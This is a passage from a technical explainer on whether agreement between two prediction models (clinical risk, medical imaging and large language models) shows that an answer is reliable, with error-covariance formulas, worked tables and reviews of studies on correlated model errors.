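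The formula also gives any two patients with the same GRACE risk the same unreliability score, however different their ages and blood pressures, because *U* depends on the patient only through that risk. A hospital could therefore replace the second model with a list of GRACE risks to distrust. This may also account for part of GRACE's near-random performance in the top 1%. If the flagged patients all have similar GRACE risks, GRACE has little to rank them by, though that wouldn't explain why it underestimated their risk. The paper defines another version that estimates risk from all of a patient's inputs, which would avoid the problem, but the researchers used this one because it was easier to calculate.

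When the outcome is rare, high-risk predictions tend to be the unreliable ones because the training data contain few deaths. MIT News' *Technique reveals whether models of patient risk are accurate* reports that patients with unreliable predictions tended to be older and have more cardiac risk factors. A gate built on this score would therefore withhold its label most often from the patients whose treatment depends most on the prediction. Suppose a model calls 50 of 1,000 patients high-risk, and the gate withholds its label from 10 of those 50 and from no one else. Coverage is 99% overall but only 80% among high-risk patients, so a hospital should report the two figures separately.

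The warning could also do harm if a doctor takes "unreliable" to mean that the patient is probably safer than the score suggests, and treats less aggressively. In the GRACE data, that would have been a mistake for the patients with the most unreliable 1% of scores.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a low *U* is weaker evidence than a high one. If the inputs can't distinguish patients who will die from those who will survive, both estimates will be poor but may still match.

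### Another algorithm or other inputs

Switching to a different algorithm is easy but may change the errors very little. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, predicted California house prices with several algorithms trained on the same data. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, made errors that correlated strongly with each other and with those of a more traditional statistical model. Two small neural networks made errors similar to each other's and to those of a plain linear regression.

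The researchers also trained eight XGBoost models, each without one input. Removing a weak input, such as the age of the housing, left the errors strongly correlated because the models still relied on location and income. To get different errors, a developer has to remove inputs that matter, but this makes the second model less accurate and brings back the false alarms.

Medical imaging offers a more direct measurement. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested models that outline structures such as polyps, brain tumours and parts of the eye. Each model was built on one of 11 *encoders*, networks that had already learned general visual features from large image collections. The team counted a result as a failure if its accuracy was in the worst third, then calculated how many independent models a group was worth:

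effective size = M ÷ (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Here *M* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their failures. Four models count as four independent models if *ρ* is 0, but only as one if *ρ* is 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, four models count as 1.6 independent models and two count as 1.33.

Groups of four models with different encoders had average effective sizes ranging from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc at the back of the eye. Five models of one design, each trained on a different four-fifths of the same eye images, had a lower effective size of 1.26.

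More thorough training could also make the models more alike. When the team retrained the encoders themselves on images of the optic cup, the hollow in the centre of the disc, the effective size of a group of four models fell from 2.42 to about 1.7. A group that looks diverse before local training may be less so afterwards, which is a reason to measure the overlap on the finished models.

Two models that read the same image may both miss whatever the image doesn't show. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared an AI tool with radiologists on the mammograms of 454 women who had developed cancer in the other breast. The AI tool and the radiologists missed 145 of the same cancers, compared with about 85 expected from their separate miss rates if the misses had been unrelated. Doctors had found many of the missed cancers by ultrasound, MRI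 or other means. A second model that reads ultrasound might have exposed some of these errors, but another mammogram model would probably have missed many of the same cancers.

Readers of the same image don't always share so many misses. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared an AI system with one emergency physician on chest X-rays from 920 patients, using CT scans to establish what was there. Both readers missed the same 22.4% of nodules and masses, close to the 24.7% expected if their misses were unrelated. For collapsed lungs, they both missed the same 1.5%, compared with an expected 4.5%. One reader often found what the other had overlooked, so the signs must have been visible on many of the X-rays. A second reader of the same image can correct such oversights but can't supply information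 that the image lacks.

### Another hospital or another outcome

A second model trained on another hospital's records can expose errors that come from local habits. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested models that classify cancers from images of tissue by comparing each new sample with the most similar samples whose cancer type was known. In every model tested, when the similar samples indicated the wrong cancer, they came from the same medical centre as the new sample more often than chance would predict. The models were partly matching samples by how the centre prepared or scanned its slides. A second model trained on a different centre's slides would be less likely to make the same false match.

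But choosing a model from a different institution doesn't guarantee different training data. Choi and colleagues also compared two publicly released systems that outline abdominal organs, MRSegmentator and TotalSegmentator. On CT scans, two MRSegmentator models and one TotalSegmentator model together had an effective size of 1.07, barely more than a single model. The systems share a basic design, and MRSegmentator's developers used TotalSegmentator to help produce some of their training labels. A hospital choosing a second model should therefore ask who labelled its training data and whether they used software to help. The outside model may also make more errors on local patients, so the hospital has to weigh the extra false alarms against the first model's errors that it helps catch.

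Training the second model to predict a different outcome can reveal wrong labels, even when both models use data from the same hospital. In the pneumonia example, the primary model learned from the diagnoses that doctors entered on arrival. The second model could learn to predict whether a later heart ultrasound showed heart failure. If it gives the breathless woman a high probability of heart failure, the software can withhold its high-confidence rating from "pneumonia", even though doctors entered that diagnosis for every similar patient on arrival.

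This works only if the second outcome comes from a separate process. A discharge diagnosis that staff copied from the arrival notes would repeat the mistake. Doctors also order heart ultrasounds mainly for patients they already suspect of having heart problems, so the second model would learn little about the patients nobody thought to test. For patients with both pneumonia and heart failure, the two models may seem to conflict when both are right.

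## Measuring how much agreement raises the chance of being right

After choosing a second model, a hospital has to find out how much agreement between the two models raises the chance that an answer is right. That depends on how accurate each model is and how often both are right about the same patients. Accuracy figures from separate studies don't show how often both are right, so someone has to run both models on the same patients and compare their answers with the true diagnoses.

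### The formula for two possible answers

Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the primary model is right for a share *a* of patients, and the second model is right for a share *b*. If their correct answers were unrelated, both would be right for a share *ab*. In practice, they are usually right together more often than that, because some patients are easy for any model and others are hard. The *covariance*, *c*, is the share of patients for whom both models are right, minus *ab*.

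The share for whom both are wrong grows by the same amount. The second model's total number of correct answers is fixed, so every extra patient it gets right along with the primary model leaves one fewer correct answer among the primary model's mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong for a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*. With only two possible answers, two wrong models must agree, so:

coverage = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c

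accuracy under agreement = (ab + c) ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c)

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, with a primary model that is right for 85% of them and a second model that is right for 80%.

| Covariance *c* | Both right | Both wrong (shared errors) | Coverage | Accuracy under agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | 30 | 71% | 95.8% |
| 0.06 | 740 | 90 | 83% | 89.2% |
| 0.12 | 800 | 150 | 95% | 84.2% |

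The last row has the largest covariance that these two accuracies allow. The second model is right only where the primary model is also right, so it shares all 150 of the primary model's errors, and all 50 disagreements are false alarms. A prediction labelled high-confidence is then slightly less likely to be right than a prediction from the primary model alone (84.2% against 85%).

The gate raises accuracy only if the primary model is less accurate when the two models disagree than it is overall. If both models are right more than half the time, *c* must therefore be below *a*(1 − *a*)(2*b* − 1) ÷ (2*a* − 1), which is about 0.109 here.

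An agreement gate can therefore be useful or harmful with the same two model accuracies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. The shared error rate is 0.5% if the errors are unrelated and 5% if the weaker model repeats all of the better one's mistakes. When researchers have studied two tests only in isolation, the simplest approach is to assume that their results are unrelated among patients with the same true condition. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this a strong assumption. It also makes an agreement gate look good, since it corresponds to the first row of the table.

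With more than two possible answers, two wrong models may disagree, so the gate can catch some cases that both get wrong. If the models in the first row chose the same wrong diagnosis for only 15 of the 30 patients they both got wrong, accuracy under agreement would be 97.8%. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for repeated answers from one model. Agreement can be high and wrong only if the errors concentrate on a single wrong answer, as when heart failure looks like pneumonia.

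### A positive answer needs its own estimate

The formula averages over positive and negative answers, which can differ greatly in reliability when a disease is rare. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and each model detects 90% of the patients who have it (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*). The table gives the results for 10,000 patients. In the last row, each model shares half of its false positives with the other.

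| | Positives: with disease | Positives: without disease | Positives that are right | Negatives that are right | All labelled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 450 | 950 | 32% | 99.4% | 90.0% |
| Two models agree, errors unrelated | 405 | 95 | 81% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Two models agree, half of false positives shared | 405 | 475 | 46% | 99.9% | 94.6% |

In the last row, a hospital could truthfully report that 94.6% of its high-confidence predictions were right, even though most of its high-confidence predictions of "disease present" were wrong. The overall figure is high because more than 8,000 of the 8,960 agreed answers are negative, and negatives are nearly always right at this prevalence. Positive and negative predictions therefore need separate estimates of how likely they are to be right and, if the estimates differ this much, separate labels.

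A single covariance also doesn't show whether the models' shared errors fall on people with the disease or people without it. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses a separate covariance for each group. In the last row of the table, the covariance is zero for people with the disease and 0.04 for people without it. Both models then give a false positive for 5% of healthy people, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. Because healthy people outnumber patients with the disease by 19 to 1, this small covariance lowers the chance that a positive answer from both models is correct from 81% to 46%.

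The same arithmetic applies to commercial products. In the Swedish study of brain-bleed detectors, 4.5% of patients had a bleed. Järlevi and colleagues measured specificities of 97.2%, 97.5% and 99.0% for the three products, but only 51%, 54% and 80% of positive answers, respectively, were right.

Reliability measured in one population can also mislead in another. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) built a gate from five neural networks that recommended a biopsy only if the networks largely agreed and gave a high probability of cancer. About 95% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules, but 71% of the images in the dataset showed malignant nodules. The team calculated that if 5% of nodules were malignant, and the gate still recommended biopsies for the same proportions of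 malignant and benign images, 29% of its recommendations would be for malignant nodules.

*AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the overall figure can leave out. The study ran two products that detect fluid in the knee joint on 123 X-rays, 69 of which showed fluid according to radiologists. It didn't test an agreement gate, but its counts are detailed enough to construct one. The table takes RBfracture, the more accurate product, as the primary model and BoneView as the second.

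| Answers | X-rays | RBfracture right |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "fluid" | 28 | 28 (100%) |
| Both say "no fluid" | 65 | 49 (75%) |
| Disagree | 30 | 24 (80%) |

When the two products agreed, they were right in 77 of 93 cases (82.8%), barely better than RBfracture alone (82.1%). Agreement did make positive results more reliable, since all the agreed positives were right, compared with 91% of RBfracture's positives overall. Agreed negatives were right 75% of the time, about the same as RBfracture's negatives overall (74%), and were less reliable than RBfracture's predictions when the products disagreed. A hospital might therefore justify a high-confidence label when both products report fluid, but not when both report no fluid.

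Even the good result for positives may not be due to agreement. BoneView reported fluid 29 times and was right every time, so its positives would have been just as convincing without RBfracture. Huhtanen and colleagues concluded that the two products differ mainly in their thresholds for reporting fluid.

### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

All these figures depend on knowing the true diagnoses, which can take months to collect. Disagreements are available immediately, and in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found conditions in which they reveal the error rate.

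The team trained pairs of neural networks of the same design to recognise objects in small photographs. When the two networks learned from separate photographs, they disagreed on 35.4% of new ones, and each was wrong on 34.1% on average. When they learned from the same photographs in a different order, they disagreed on 30.2%, and each was wrong on 33.5% on average. The second result is surprising because networks trained on identical data might be expected to disagree much less often than they err.

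Jiang and colleagues proved that this follows from calibration. Training the same kind of model many times, with some random variation each time, produces an ensemble. The ensemble is calibrated if, among patients for whom 70% of the models predict pneumonia, 70% have it, and likewise for every other percentage and diagnosis. The theorem is that, for a calibrated ensemble, the expected disagreement between two randomly chosen models equals the expected error rate of one.

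The proof for two possible answers is short. Take 100 patients for each of whom 70% of the models predict pneumonia.

- Two randomly chosen models disagree if the first predicts pneumonia and the second doesn't (0.7 × 0.3), or the reverse (0.3 × 0.7). On average, that happens for 42 of the 100 patients.
- Because the ensemble is calibrated, 70 of the patients have pneumonia. A randomly chosen model misses 30% of them, which is 21 errors. It also wrongly predicts pneumonia for 70% of the other 30 patients, which is another 21. The total is again 42.

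If we replace 70% with *q*, both shares are 2*q*(1 − *q*). They are therefore equal at every value of *q*, and so across all patients.

The theorem also implies that the models share many of their errors. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. If each model is wrong on 15% of patients and they disagree on 15%, then each is wrong alone on 7.5% and both are wrong on another 7.5%. Half of each model's errors are therefore shared, and accuracy when they agree is 77.5 ÷ 85, or 91.2%. If their errors were unrelated, it would be about 97%.

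Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular in practice. To know that disagreement equals error in a new population, a developer must check that the ensemble is calibrated there, which requires labels. With those labels, the developer could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it to the final version of their paper.

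Calibration that has been checked once may not hold on later inputs. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on one set of photographs and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on new photographs from the same set. It was also worse overall on a collection that included pictures from another source. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where a high disagreement rate would be most informative.

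Despite this critique, the error rate in the same experiment rose almost linearly with disagreement, although calibration couldn't explain why. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, similarly reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between agreement and accuracy on a dataset where calibration was poor, higher than on one where calibration was better. A hospital could reasonably treat a sudden rise in disagreement as a reason to check its primary model, but it couldn't determine the error rate from the disagreement rate.

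Even that use would fail for the miscoded heart failure in the pneumonia example, because models that make the same mistake don't disagree about it. Checking calibration against the same uncorrected records wouldn't reveal the error, because the models' wrong predictions would match the incorrect diagnoses recorded there.

### What an average can tell a doctor about one patient

The disagreement rate equals the error rate only when averaged over a population. Jiang and colleagues point out that the two differ on individual cases. The models disagree more often than they err on many images and less often on many others, and these differences roughly cancel out. An agreement gate uses disagreement to sort individual patients, so it can't rely on that cancellation.

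Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, trained a set of networks and compared two quantities for each test image. The *squared bias* is how far the networks' average prediction was from the correct answer, and the *variance* is how widely the individual predictions scattered around that average. Among images that the networks classified correctly, the two were nearly equal, so the predictions scattered more when their average was further from the correct answer. Among misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance. The networks therefore disagreed too little, given how wrong they were, on the images that an agreement-based gate needs to catch.

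This means the amount of disagreement can't stand in for the probability of error, although agreement can still be useful, since misclassified images may show more scatter than correct ones. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* proves that, in the extreme case, agreement can approach 100% while the majority answer is almost always wrong.

A hospital can make a more modest claim about a patient, such as "when both models predicted pneumonia in patients like this one, 81% had it". This figure is still an average, but it covers a group that the hospital has defined and counted. Its usefulness depends on the group's size and how closely the group resembles the patient.

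### How to calibrate the label

A hospital can produce such a figure in five steps.

1. Collect patients whose records neither model learned from, with diagnoses that don't depend on the models or on the coding habits behind the training data. The sample must include patients on whom the models agree.
2. Run both models on every patient and fill in the four-outcome table separately for each predicted answer. Then repeat it for patient groups that matter locally, such as older patients or those from a particular ward. For the disagreements, also record how often the fallback recommendation would have been right.
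3. If the sample contains more sick patients than the clinic sees, reweight the results to the clinic's prevalence.
4. Put a confidence interval around every figure that will appear on the screen.
5. Plot the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage, and compare the gate with the primary model's own confidence.

Developers who set a threshold and measure its accuracy on the same patients will overestimate how well it works. Sadib and colleagues divided their 5,000 thyroid images into 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for recalibrating the probabilities, 400 for setting the gate's thresholds and 1,000 for the final test, and they rotated the test images five times. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so the team couldn't rule out that images of one person fell on both sides of a split. A hospital using its own records can prevent this by keeping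 all of a patient's images in the same part.

Confidence intervals matter most when the results look perfect. Suppose both models predict "no bleed" for 300 patients and are right every time. If their true error rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99^300), so the result is compatible with an error rate of about 1%. If only 30 of those patients were over 80, the hospital couldn't rule out an error rate of nearly 10% in that group. Similarly, Huhtanen and colleagues give an interval of 88% to 100% for BoneView's 29 correct positives out of 29.

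Measuring this takes more patients when the disease is rare. In the example with 5% prevalence and unrelated errors, the two models agree on a positive answer for 500 of 10,000 patients. At that rate, the hospital would need about 6,000 patients to obtain 300 agreed positives, and more to study them by age or ward.

The curve in the fifth step is called a *risk–coverage curve*. To draw it from a model's confidence, the developer sorts the patients from the most confident prediction to the least, accepts the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and records the error rate among the accepted predictions each time. An agreement gate with two models and yes-or-no answers produces one point, because each patient either passes or doesn't. If that point lies below the primary model's curve, selecting patients by agreement gives a lower error rate than selecting them by the primary model's confidence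 at the same coverage.

Suppose the gate passes 83% of patients and is right for 89.2% of them, as in the second row of the first table. That is better than the primary model's 85% overall, but a simple confidence threshold would do better still, without a second model, if the primary model is right for 91% of the 83% of patients it is most confident about.

Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, the *AURC* (area under the risk–coverage curve), where lower is better. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) cites a criticism that AURC gives too much weight to confident failures. Sadib and colleagues therefore also report a version that counts accepted errors as a share of all patients, including those the gate rejected. For an agreement gate, that share is the agree-and-wrong cell of the four-outcome table divided by the total. A hospital will eventually use only one point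 on the curve, and choosing that point is a separate problem from measuring the curve.

### Does agreement add to the primary model's own probability?

Models tend to agree on easy cases, and the primary model is usually more confident about those cases. Agreement can therefore predict correctness without adding information beyond the primary model's probability. To test whether it adds any, the hospital should first recalibrate the primary model. Then, among patients for whom that model has the same confidence, the hospital should compare how often the model's answer is correct when the second model agrees and when it disagrees.

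Suppose a primary model makes predictions at 90% confidence for 300 patients, and a second model agrees with it on 200 of them. If the primary model is right 90% of the time whether or not the second model agrees, the second model has added nothing. If the primary model is right on 95% of the agreements and 80% of the disagreements, its overall accuracy is still 90%, but agreement now shows which predictions are more likely to be right.

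A logistic regression makes the same comparison at all levels of confidence at once:

log-odds that the primary model is right = α + β × (log-odds of its recalibrated confidence) + γ × (1 if the models agree, 0 if not)

The developer fits this on half of the labelled patients, separately for each predicted answer, and fits another version without the agreement term. If the full version doesn't predict errors in the other half better than the version without the term, the hospital has no evidence that the second model is worth its cost. Resampling the test patients many times shows whether a small improvement could be luck.

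Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, ran this kind of test on small language models answering 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with a copy whose internal numbers were stored less precisely. They measured how well each signal ranked wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller model's own uncertainty scored 0.682, and the best measure of disagreement scored 0.684. Adding disagreement to the model's confidence measures raised the score by 0.009 for that model and by 0.003 for a larger one, a gain that could have been chance. Recalibration improved the smaller model's stated confidence far more, cutting its average error from 18 percentage points to about 3.

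A copy is the least promising kind of second model, so that result may be weak evidence about models from different hospitals. The thyroid study is closer to clinical use, though its five networks also shared their training images and differed only in their random starting points. Sadib and colleagues measured disagreement as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. This is zero if all the networks give the same probability and grows as they diverge. Ranking the images by disagreement gave an AURC of 0.045, compared with 0.031 for the confidence of the averaged prediction. Ranking them by a single network's confidence gave an average AURC of 0.032, so on this measure a hospital would have done better using one network's confidence than the disagreement among all five.

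The gate's most dangerous mistake, suggesting that a malignant nodule needed no biopsy, was also more common with disagreement than with the ensemble's confidence. It affected 0.39% of malignant nodules when the team used disagreement to decide which images to send to a radiologist and 0.14% when they used the ensemble's confidence, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers kept disagreement as their main signal because they had set out to study it, but acknowledged that it wasn't the best at ranking errors.

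Combining models can still help rank predictions from safe to risky. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), an ensemble of two networks with different designs ranked them more accurately than the better single network. Its AURC was half as high, and the improvement appeared in all five rounds of testing. But its probabilities were less well calibrated in four of the five, and it missed 14 abnormal images, compared with 10 for the single network. A hospital that labels predictions with a particular reliability needs to check both ranking and calibration.

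### DEGRE, a learned rejection rule

A simple gate treats every disagreement alike. In *DEGRE*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues instead used a small neural network to decide which predictions to reject. They first trained three or five networks on the same medical images and averaged their probabilities. From that average they calculated a confidence score and what they called a disagreement score. They then used separate validation images to train the small network to predict from these two scores whether the ensemble was wrong. The system rejects a prediction if the estimated chance of error exceeds a threshold, which the team chose by aiming for 99% accuracy among accepted images and a 5% rejection rate.

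The team tested DEGRE on 12 public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images and reports an average AURC 68.2% lower than that of a standard ensemble with a confidence threshold. The table shows results for five networks on the six datasets for which the paper gives full figures. Each cell lists the standard ensemble first.

| Dataset | AURC | Accuracy of accepted images | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
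| COVID-19, X-ray | 0.0009 → 0.0008 | 99.7% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 4.3% |
| COVID-19, CT | 0.0058 → 0.0020 | 98.8% → 98.9% | 7.8% → 4.3% |
| Intracranial Hemorrhage, CT | 0.0221 → 0.0043 | 94.8% → 95.4% | 4.6% → 7.4% |
| Head CT Hemorrhage | 0.0334 → 0.0089 | 92.0% → 92.9% | 16.7% → 6.7% |
| Brain Tumor, MRI | 0.0003 → 0.0002 | 99.7% → 100% | 3.3% → 2.8% |
| Brain Cancer, MRI | 0.0002 → 0.0001 | 100% → 100% | 7.1% → 6.0% |

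At the thresholds the team chose, accuracy on accepted images rose by less than one percentage point on every dataset. DEGRE's clearer benefit was rejecting fewer images on five of the six datasets, which would save radiologists' time. The two brain-bleed datasets account for about nine-tenths of the total fall in AURC, and one of them, Head CT Hemorrhage, seems to have been tiny. Its rates are consistent with a test set of 30 images, of which the standard ensemble accepted 25 and DEGRE accepted 28, with each getting 2 wrong.

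It is also doubtful that disagreement produced the gains. DEGRE's disagreement score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the average spreads its probability over the possible answers, not whether the individual networks differ. Two networks that both give a 60% chance of a bleed get the same score as two that give 90% and 30%, because both pairs average 60%. With only two possible answers, the entropy depends entirely on the confidence score, so adding it as a second input provides no new information. Sadib and colleagues' measure would give the two pairs different scores because it subtracts the individual networks' uncertainty.

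The paper compares DEGRE with a confidence threshold and with a fixed formula that combines confidence and disagreement. The fixed formula beat confidence alone on the small head CT dataset (0.0282 against 0.0334) and lost to it on the COVID-19 CT scans (0.0081 against 0.0058). The results are evidence that a hospital might benefit from learning its rejection rule, but they don't show whether a second model's disagreement should be one of the inputs, because the researchers didn't report a version of DEGRE that used confidence alone.

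## When both models are language models

A hospital knows which patients' records went into a pneumonia model it trained itself, but it rarely knows what went into a *large language model*, a program that learns from an enormous body of text and can summarise a patient's notes, answer questions about them or suggest a diagnosis. A vendor may present a second language model as an independent opinion on the first, but it is hard to show that the two learned from different data.

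Developers train language models on much of the same public text, including websites, books and medical abstracts. Some also train their models on answers generated by other models, which can pass a mistake from one model to the next. Most companies don't publish a list of their training data, so an outsider can't check how much of it two models share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and that they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two companies' models. A hospital that used one model to check the other would unknowingly have been using a near copy.

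### How often language models give the same wrong answer

When both models answer a question with several possible answers incorrectly, a gate misses the error only if they choose the same wrong answer. With four options, two wrong models would match a third of the time if they picked at random among the wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors* measured this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice exam questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a smaller comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

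| Source | Models | Questions | Matches expected by chance | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors* | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 33% | 60% |
| *Correlated Errors* | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 13% | 42% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models | 46 graduate-level science questions | 27–38% | 50–71% |

Ding's chance figures account for each model's answering tendencies, such as avoiding option D. His sample is small, with only 12 to 15 questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and the result for the largest Claude model could be luck. But the direction is the same in all three rows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate among 15 models, with those that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

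Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and found 107 that every model got wrong. Of the three questions the paper reproduces, one refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and another has a garbled correct option. In the third, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No independent clinician has ruled on these questions, so the true number of shared errors is unknown.

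A faulty answer key makes agreement look less reliable than it is, whereas miscoded hospital records can make it look more reliable.

### Stronger models and models from other companies

More accurate models seem to share a larger proportion of their errors. In the 71-model collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression in *Correlated Errors* predicts about 74%. A shared developer added only 2 percentage points. In the 349-model collection, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared basic design added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

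*CGBench* (2025), a test of clinical genetics tasks, supports the same conclusion. On one task, most pairs of models gave the same answer 40–60% of the time, but *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before answering, agreed far more often. For 74.6% of the samples, no model gave the right answer, which means much of that agreement was probably on wrong answers.

A hospital may still be safer with stronger models, even though their errors match more often. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, which makes 120 shared errors. Two strong models might both be wrong on only 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 74% of them, which makes about 44. Disagreement would then expose 26% of the questions that both strong models get wrong, compared with 40% for the weak pair.

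Buying the second model from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true-or-false claims. They mostly used *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family). With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

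The improvement is small because, as the earlier covariance formula shows, the number of shared errors also depends on how often each model is wrong. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and with 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the model from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25%, the figure rises to 9.5%, which cancels most of the benefit.

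Adding more models also has limits. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

Pairs alone can't settle how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 of 100 patients, and any two are both wrong on 8. Those may be the same 8 patients for every pair, in which case all three models fail on them. Or each pair may fail on a different 8, in which case all three never fail together. A hospital that wants unanimity among several models therefore has to count their joint errors directly. (On open-ended maths problems, models that all fail may still give different answers, so a gate could catch some of Chen's 17.)

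Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the true answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "this patient's potassium is above the normal range" and "this patient's potassium is not above the normal range". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, the method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses the rest because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one never contradict themselves.

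### When one model agrees with itself

A cheaper product asks one model the same question several times and reports how often the answers match. This *self-agreement* can reveal that the model doesn't strongly favour any one answer, but it can't reveal a learned error that the model repeats each time, such as labelling heart failure as pneumonia.

Suppose three sources, each starting from even odds, put the probability of pneumonia at 70%. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If one model gives the same answer three times from the same notes, the probability is still 70%. Two different language models usually fall somewhere between these cases, and the vendor has to measure how independent they are.

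Self-agreement also depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. At zero, a model usually gives the same answer every time, so perfect self-agreement carries no information.

When a language model answers the same question repeatedly with randomness switched on, its agreement with itself gives some information about whether the answer is right. In Ding's main experiment, students on a graduate course wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each question. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for all its answers. Self-agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of the model, which was right 64% of the time when it reached the same 80% level, compared with 52% overall.

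A smaller test of the Claude models showed a similar pattern. When self-agreement was high, accuracy rose from 63% to 80% for the mid-sized model but only from 58% to 64% for the largest. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these percentages may be out of date. Still, a vendor shouldn't assume that self-agreement becomes more informative as models improve.

Changing the question is a harder test than repeating it. When Ding reordered the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%, so some of the apparent confidence had come from an option's position. Some errors remained undetectable even when the wording varied. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried them.

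### Two clinical systems built on agreement

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems on 2,000 emergency department cases. Three were Claude models, and the fourth was one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to a database of medical abstracts. The systems predicted each patient's triage level (how urgently they needed care), which specialists should see them and their diagnosis. The article describes agreement between models as "a measure of quality" that indicates reliable predictions.

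The accuracy figures give that inference little support. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often, on 83.9% of predictions when averaged over triage and specialty. But on average they chose the exact triage level for only about 63% and 65% of patients. If their agreement on triage alone were also 83.9%, they would agree on 839 of 1,000 patients and both be right on at most 633. They would give at least 206 patients the same wrong triage level, so when they agreed, they would be right at most about 75% of the time.

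The article's main table averages the two tasks, so the actual figure for triage could be higher or lower. A wrong triage level also isn't always dangerous. When Gaber and colleagues accepted predictions one level too urgent, except for the most urgent patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was about 82%.

Their view has some support. The systems ranked in the same order on agreement with the others and on exact triage accuracy. That is weak evidence from four related systems, though, and it concerns which system is better overall. The article doesn't compare accuracy on agreed and disagreed cases.

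Another problem with the specialty results is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet created the answer key. The hospital records didn't say which specialist each patient needed, so Claude chose one based on the patient's final diagnosis. Four clinicians checked a sample and rated 81.5% of these labels correct on average and most of the others acceptable. But if Claude tends to match a certain condition with the wrong specialist, its predictions and the answer key may contain the same mistake. Gaber and colleagues did not propose the systems for direct clinical use.

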